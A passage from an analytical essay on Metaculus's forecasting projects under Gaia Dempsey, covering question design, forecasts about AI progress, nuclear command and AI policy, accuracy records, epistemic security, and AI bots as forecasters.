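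The 11 questions for the *Effective Institutions Project*, which began in October 2023, were even less tied to a specific decision. Metaculus took them from the organization's newsletter on developments at powerful institutions, hoping to improve strategic decisions "both at EIP and in the wider ecosystem". A newsletter is a good source of important topics, but forecasters can't learn from it who is about to make which decision.

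### Questions, effort and willing institutions

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who had used Metaculus since March 2020, believed a forecast matters only if someone writes a question whose answer would affect an important decision, the crowd answers it well enough to deserve trust, and the decision-maker is willing to listen. He thought most of the trouble lay in the first two steps, at least among effective altruist organizations, because he had seen some of them ask for forecasts and not get useful ones.

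Lifland blamed the incentives for much of this. Metaculus's rankings rewarded spending a little time on many questions, though an important one might need days of research. To move up the leaderboard, he spent several months forecasting every question due to resolve within 18 months, before deciding that he should study fewer questions in depth. He also noticed that when he explained his reasoning, the crowd moved towards his forecast, which gave him an incentive not to share it. On a set of animal welfare questions from Rethink Priorities, most of the comments seemed to come from the person who had written the questions.

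Lifland suggested starting with two people who disagree and looking for a near-term event that would show which was right. He also wanted platforms to give important questions more weight in the rankings and to pay for insightful comments. The climate tournament paid for comments, but its mandate question still had none, so modest prizes are probably not enough.

The Virginia case mostly supports his view. The department was willing and helped write the questions, yet few of them bore directly on a decision. But effective altruist organizations are unusually fond of forecasting, so his doubts about reluctance as an explanation may not apply to governments that have never asked for a probability.

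Chevalier later listed similar requirements for forecasts. People must be able to trust them, interpret them and see their relevance. He wrote that "newcomers do not know what to do with a 75% forecast" and need to see where it came from. He also proposed asking of every question, "Would a definite answer actually change anyone's mind?"

Metaculus could easily check whether a forecast might change a decision. Before opening a question, it could ask the official what they would do if the forecast came back at 20%, and what they would do at 80%. If the answers are the same, even a perfect forecast won't change the decision. If they differ, a written record of both would let someone check later whether the official followed the forecast. Nearly all of these projects lack that evidence.

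## Forecasting AI and its use in governance

Dempsey made her main statement about AI in September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She wrote that AI development promises "both enormous risks and opportunities for society". Metaculus was therefore building a team to forecast it and "help humankind navigate this crucial period". She put Lawrence Phillips, a machine learning engineer at the company, in charge and advertised three more jobs.

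She seems to have said little else about AI in public, so her position is mainly this general case for forecasting it. In February 2023 she and Deger Turan, who later succeeded her, gave a talk on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Duettmann and Erkers (2023), in *Existential Hope Day 2023*, report that the two thought structured forecasting exercises could shape policy discussions and described how hard it is to bridge the gap between policymakers and forecasters. Their summary of the talk does not separate her points from his.

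Dempsey took her most specific position on AI policy by signing a March 2023 letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), an unofficial copy of the names, includes her and Metaculus's chief technology officer. Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre was executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.

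Metaculus asked its users whether five technology leaders, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, would be on the list at the end of May, and none was. Metaculus gave the crowd a score of 82.5, which a steady forecast of about 11% would earn. The question was easy to resolve because anyone could read the list, but the answer would have been almost useless to a regulator. Metaculus was also running forecasts about a campaign its chief executive had joined. She could hardly have changed the result, but a platform's staff help decide which questions people see, and no scoring rule corrects for that.

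### When general AI will arrive

Metaculus's most quoted AI forecasts are about when someone will announce a general AI system. Two questions, both older than Phillips's team, set different bars. A single system has to pass every test in its column:

| Ability | "Weakly general" AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test (judges cannot tell it from a person) of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
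| Language and knowledge | Scores 90% on a robust Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what pronouns refer to | Scores at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a broad question-and-answer test |
| Mathematics or programming | Reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the exam | Solves 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming test on the first try |
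| Action | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

Such exact criteria prevent arguments later, but they tie the answer to what looked hard around 2020. A system that could do most office work would not count as weakly general until someone had also tested it on an Atari game. Because one system must pass all four tests, the forecast date is for the last of them, which may be the one a regulator cares about least. The crowd is also smaller than the forecasts' fame suggests. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*, a 2024 podcast interview with Turan, the host Nathan Labenz said that fewer than 1,500 people had entered their own forecasts.

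### AI in nuclear command

The AI team's first report came out the same month as Dempsey's announcement. Metaculus wrote it with the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank looking for agreements that could make a war between the United States and China less likely. In the institute's *IST to Partner with Metaculus on Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022), Dempsey said the partnership would help people understand "two of the most critical technologies of our time".

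*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) asked Pro Forecasters whether the United States and China would each build artificial neural networks into their nuclear command and control by 1 January 2028. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China. To count, a network had to be an essential component of a task such as choosing targets, planning missile trajectories or removing noise from signals, and credible public reporting had to confirm it by 1 January 2038. Use in war games did not count.

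The forecasters generally believed that China was more likely than the United States to integrate AI, because China had made AI a priority and had fewer old systems to replace. Those two numbers suggest the opposite because the forecasters doubted that the public would ever find out about Chinese integration. One of them put the chance of Chinese integration at 70% and the chance of its becoming public at 15%, for a combined chance of about 11%. For the United States, the same person gave 60% and 35%, or 21%.

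A diplomat needs both the 70% and the 60%, but Metaculus can score only the combined figures. Asking every forecaster for both parts and publishing both medians would have taken little effort. The 8% forecast for a Chinese nuclear test by 2028 had the same problem, since the forecasters generally thought a test was more likely than that but might stay secret.

### A question for a regulator

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute gathered about 20 forecasters and AI specialists for two days to look for US policies that would reduce the risk from AI. Aldred (2023) reports the median forecasts in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* and thanks Dempsey for her feedback. Only five or six people answered a typical question, and Aldred warns readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative.

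One question was whether the United States would require AI developers to report large training runs by 2026. The median forecast was 15%. Less than six months later, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about any training run using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The answer is therefore yes if the question was whether such a requirement would exist at any time before 2026, but no if it was whether a federal requirement would be in force when 2026 began. A regulator would need to know which question the 15% answered, because even a rule that lasts 15 months requires staff to read the reports.

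Although the forecast was only 15%, it could have been useful. At that probability, preparing for the rule is worthwhile if being unprepared would cost more than about 6.7 times as much as preparing. Drafting a definition of a "large" training run easily meets that condition, but setting up a whole office probably does not.

Another question, with a median of 50%, was whether three of the largest AI companies would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing to constrain the development or deployment of their systems. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about being able to control the pace of AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signers wanted the option of a pause later, rather than a pause now. The letter alone would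 not satisfy the question, since only two companies endorsed it and it did not commit them to any limit. But a regulator would learn a lot from the letter that they could not learn from the question resolving "no".

The workshop's main policy finding relied on conditional forecasts. Participants gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve their own supporting software if the government left access to AI models unrestricted, and 67% if it restricted the requests that programs could send to the models. Aldred concluded that such restrictions could have a high impact. But the 23-point gap has the same confounding problem as the climate forecasts, since a government willing to impose these restrictions would probably also be doing other things to slow AI.

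In March 2024, near the end of Dempsey's tenure, Metaculus opened two more series. The Future of AI included questions on whether the world would get an AI regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would evaluate leading models. AI Benchmarks, a collaboration with a student group at Harvard, covered test scores and whether AI agents could copy themselves and adapt without help. These forecasts could help a regulator decide when a safety rule should take effect, if the crowd is good at predicting AI progress.

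### The record on AI questions

In an older tally, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.198 on 46 resolved AI questions and 0.092 on 1,710 questions of all kinds. Lower is better, but the score on AI questions may be worse only because their outcomes were more uncertain. Even a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would average about 0.20 on events that each had a 27% chance of happening, and about 0.09 on events that each had a 10% chance.

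Comparing two forecasts of the same questions avoids this difficulty. On those 46 questions, the skill-weighted Metaculus Prediction scored 0.128. Six months before resolution, on a subset of 21 questions, it scored 0.119, while the Community Prediction scored 0.240, barely better than answering 50% every time. Some of the site's users evidently knew things that the ordinary crowd forecast did not reflect. The sample is small, and extremising may explain part of the gap. Still, the Metaculus Prediction, which has since been retired, had a much bigger advantage here than on questions in general.

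Metaculus later analyzed its AI forecasts and found a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no questions. It rejected the claim that this was close to chance, and said forecasters had done better on questions with numerical answers.

A good general record may also be a poor guide to skill on AI. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, have done worse than AI experts at predicting the course of AI, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The post counts many safety advocates among those experts and was written by a member of their movement, so it is not a neutral source. It also notes that superforecasters have proved themselves mostly on simple questions, such as who will win an election. There is less evidence on how they handle very strange events or long-term changes to a whole society.

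Although the workshop included AI specialists, at least one of its forecasts was too cautious. Participants gave a 45% chance that the open-source community would match GPT-4 by 2027, and Meta released a model that roughly matched it in July 2024.

This complicates Dempsey's view that accuracy should count for more than titles. The superforecasters had the track records, but AI specialists did better on questions about AI. Fast progress in AI could be counted as a single event, because anyone who underestimated its pace would get dozens of questions wrong. That is a fair defense of the superforecasters' general skill, but it would not help a regulator who had relied on them for all those questions.

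### Epistemic security

*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), a report for the British think tank Demos, defines epistemic security as "a society's collective ability to yield and deal in reliable and trustworthy information". It uses hypothetical crises to study how fake content and distrust of government and the news media can slow a country's response.

Public forecasts can help with part of this. People arguing about AI can usually find an example to support what they already believe, but a forecast with a date and fixed criteria makes them commit before they know the answer. Forecasters' scores also give outsiders some evidence about whom to trust. Forecasts do little against a fake video, which does its damage in hours, and they help least with the largest risks. In one large tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth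 of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while specialists gave 12%. A government deciding which group to believe can't wait for those forecasts to be scored.

Someone could also manipulate the forecasts, since Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight and many of its questions have few forecasters. On a question with 40 forecasters, about as many as the one on the pause letter had, eight new accounts would hold just over half the weight under the published formula. If all eight predicted the same number, it would become the Community Prediction. Metaculus can delete fake accounts, and real users regain weight when they update, but someone has to notice the manipulation first. An AI company facing a new rule would have a motive to try this if regulators took the forecast seriously.

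Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, make such an attack expensive but bring other problems. Astral Codex Ten describes traders who exploit badly worded criteria and, in rare cases, threaten journalists to suppress news that would cost them money.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz has a more basic objection. In her interview with Lawfare, she discusses why a healthy democracy needs uncertainty and compares AI to the Oracle of Delphi. Her worry has some merit for forecasts about laws. If legislators read that a bill has a 7% chance of passing, some will stop working on it, so the forecast will help cause the bill to fail and then receive an excellent score for accuracy.

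### AI systems as forecasters

Dempsey pictured the forecasting community as a network of citizen scientists. AI systems can now do much of the same work. Metaculus's Pro forecasters outscored a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Astral Codex Ten estimated that, as of July 2026, the best bots would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale and the top Pros 36, with bots gaining about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots would catch up around the end of 2026.

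Direct competition between humans and bots has produced similar results. Humans took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The bot also beat every human in a separate contest on financial questions. Luck plays a large part in a single tournament, and the same bot was in about 40th place partway through the summer Cup.

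It is still unclear whether bots will become much better forecasters than the best people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two prominent skeptics of near-term superintelligence, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, the bots' accuracy should level off soon.

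A forecast from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8, whereas hiring human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. At that speed, an official could get forecasts for ten versions of a policy in a morning. Phillips, who led Dempsey's AI team, and Dempsey's former chief technology officer both now work at FutureSearch. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system they built with colleagues there that writes and resolves forecasting questions. That covers most of the jobs a volunteer does on Metaculus.

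The volunteers are still useful. Bots built on similar models learn from similar data, so their errors are probably more alike than those of people with different jobs and sources. FutureSearch's bot gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040 and Preseen's gave 8.8%, but this agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Some bots also use human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes ForecastBench, a continuous test of AI forecasters. In one part of the test, models see the current market forecast before answering. If people stopped forecasting because the bots were better, those bots would lose one of their inputs.

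People may also ignore a bot's forecasts as readily as a crowd's. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten asked the same two bots about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers, and got probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. His own movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the bots were probably not good at this kind of question. If AI experts really do predict AI better than superforecasters, he may be right, but any minister who dislikes a forecast could use the same excuse to ignore it.

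Turan has been more interested in this problem than in accuracy, which Dempsey had treated as the gold standard. He told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that he was already satisfied that crowds of people or bots could forecast well, and that "usefulness is a whole different paradigm than accuracy". He imagined someone with $50 million to spend on reducing the risks from AI, who needs to know which intervention would change the outcome most. He planned to start many small copies of Metaculus, each with one goal. The answers to small questions would feed into a larger one and show which small questions were most worth answering. He admitted that people find conditional questions hard, and hoped AI tools would help.

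By 2026 he was applying this approach to jobs. Scaling Laws' *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus* (2026) presents forecasts that differ sharply from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, including a possible fall in total employment by 2035 and more pressure on entry-level workers. The episode's description calls forecasting "a form of epistemic infrastructure", a phrase Dempsey had used four years earlier. A labor department could use the disagreement now by checking which of the Bureau's assumptions about AI the forecasters reject, although it would not know who was right about employment until 2035.
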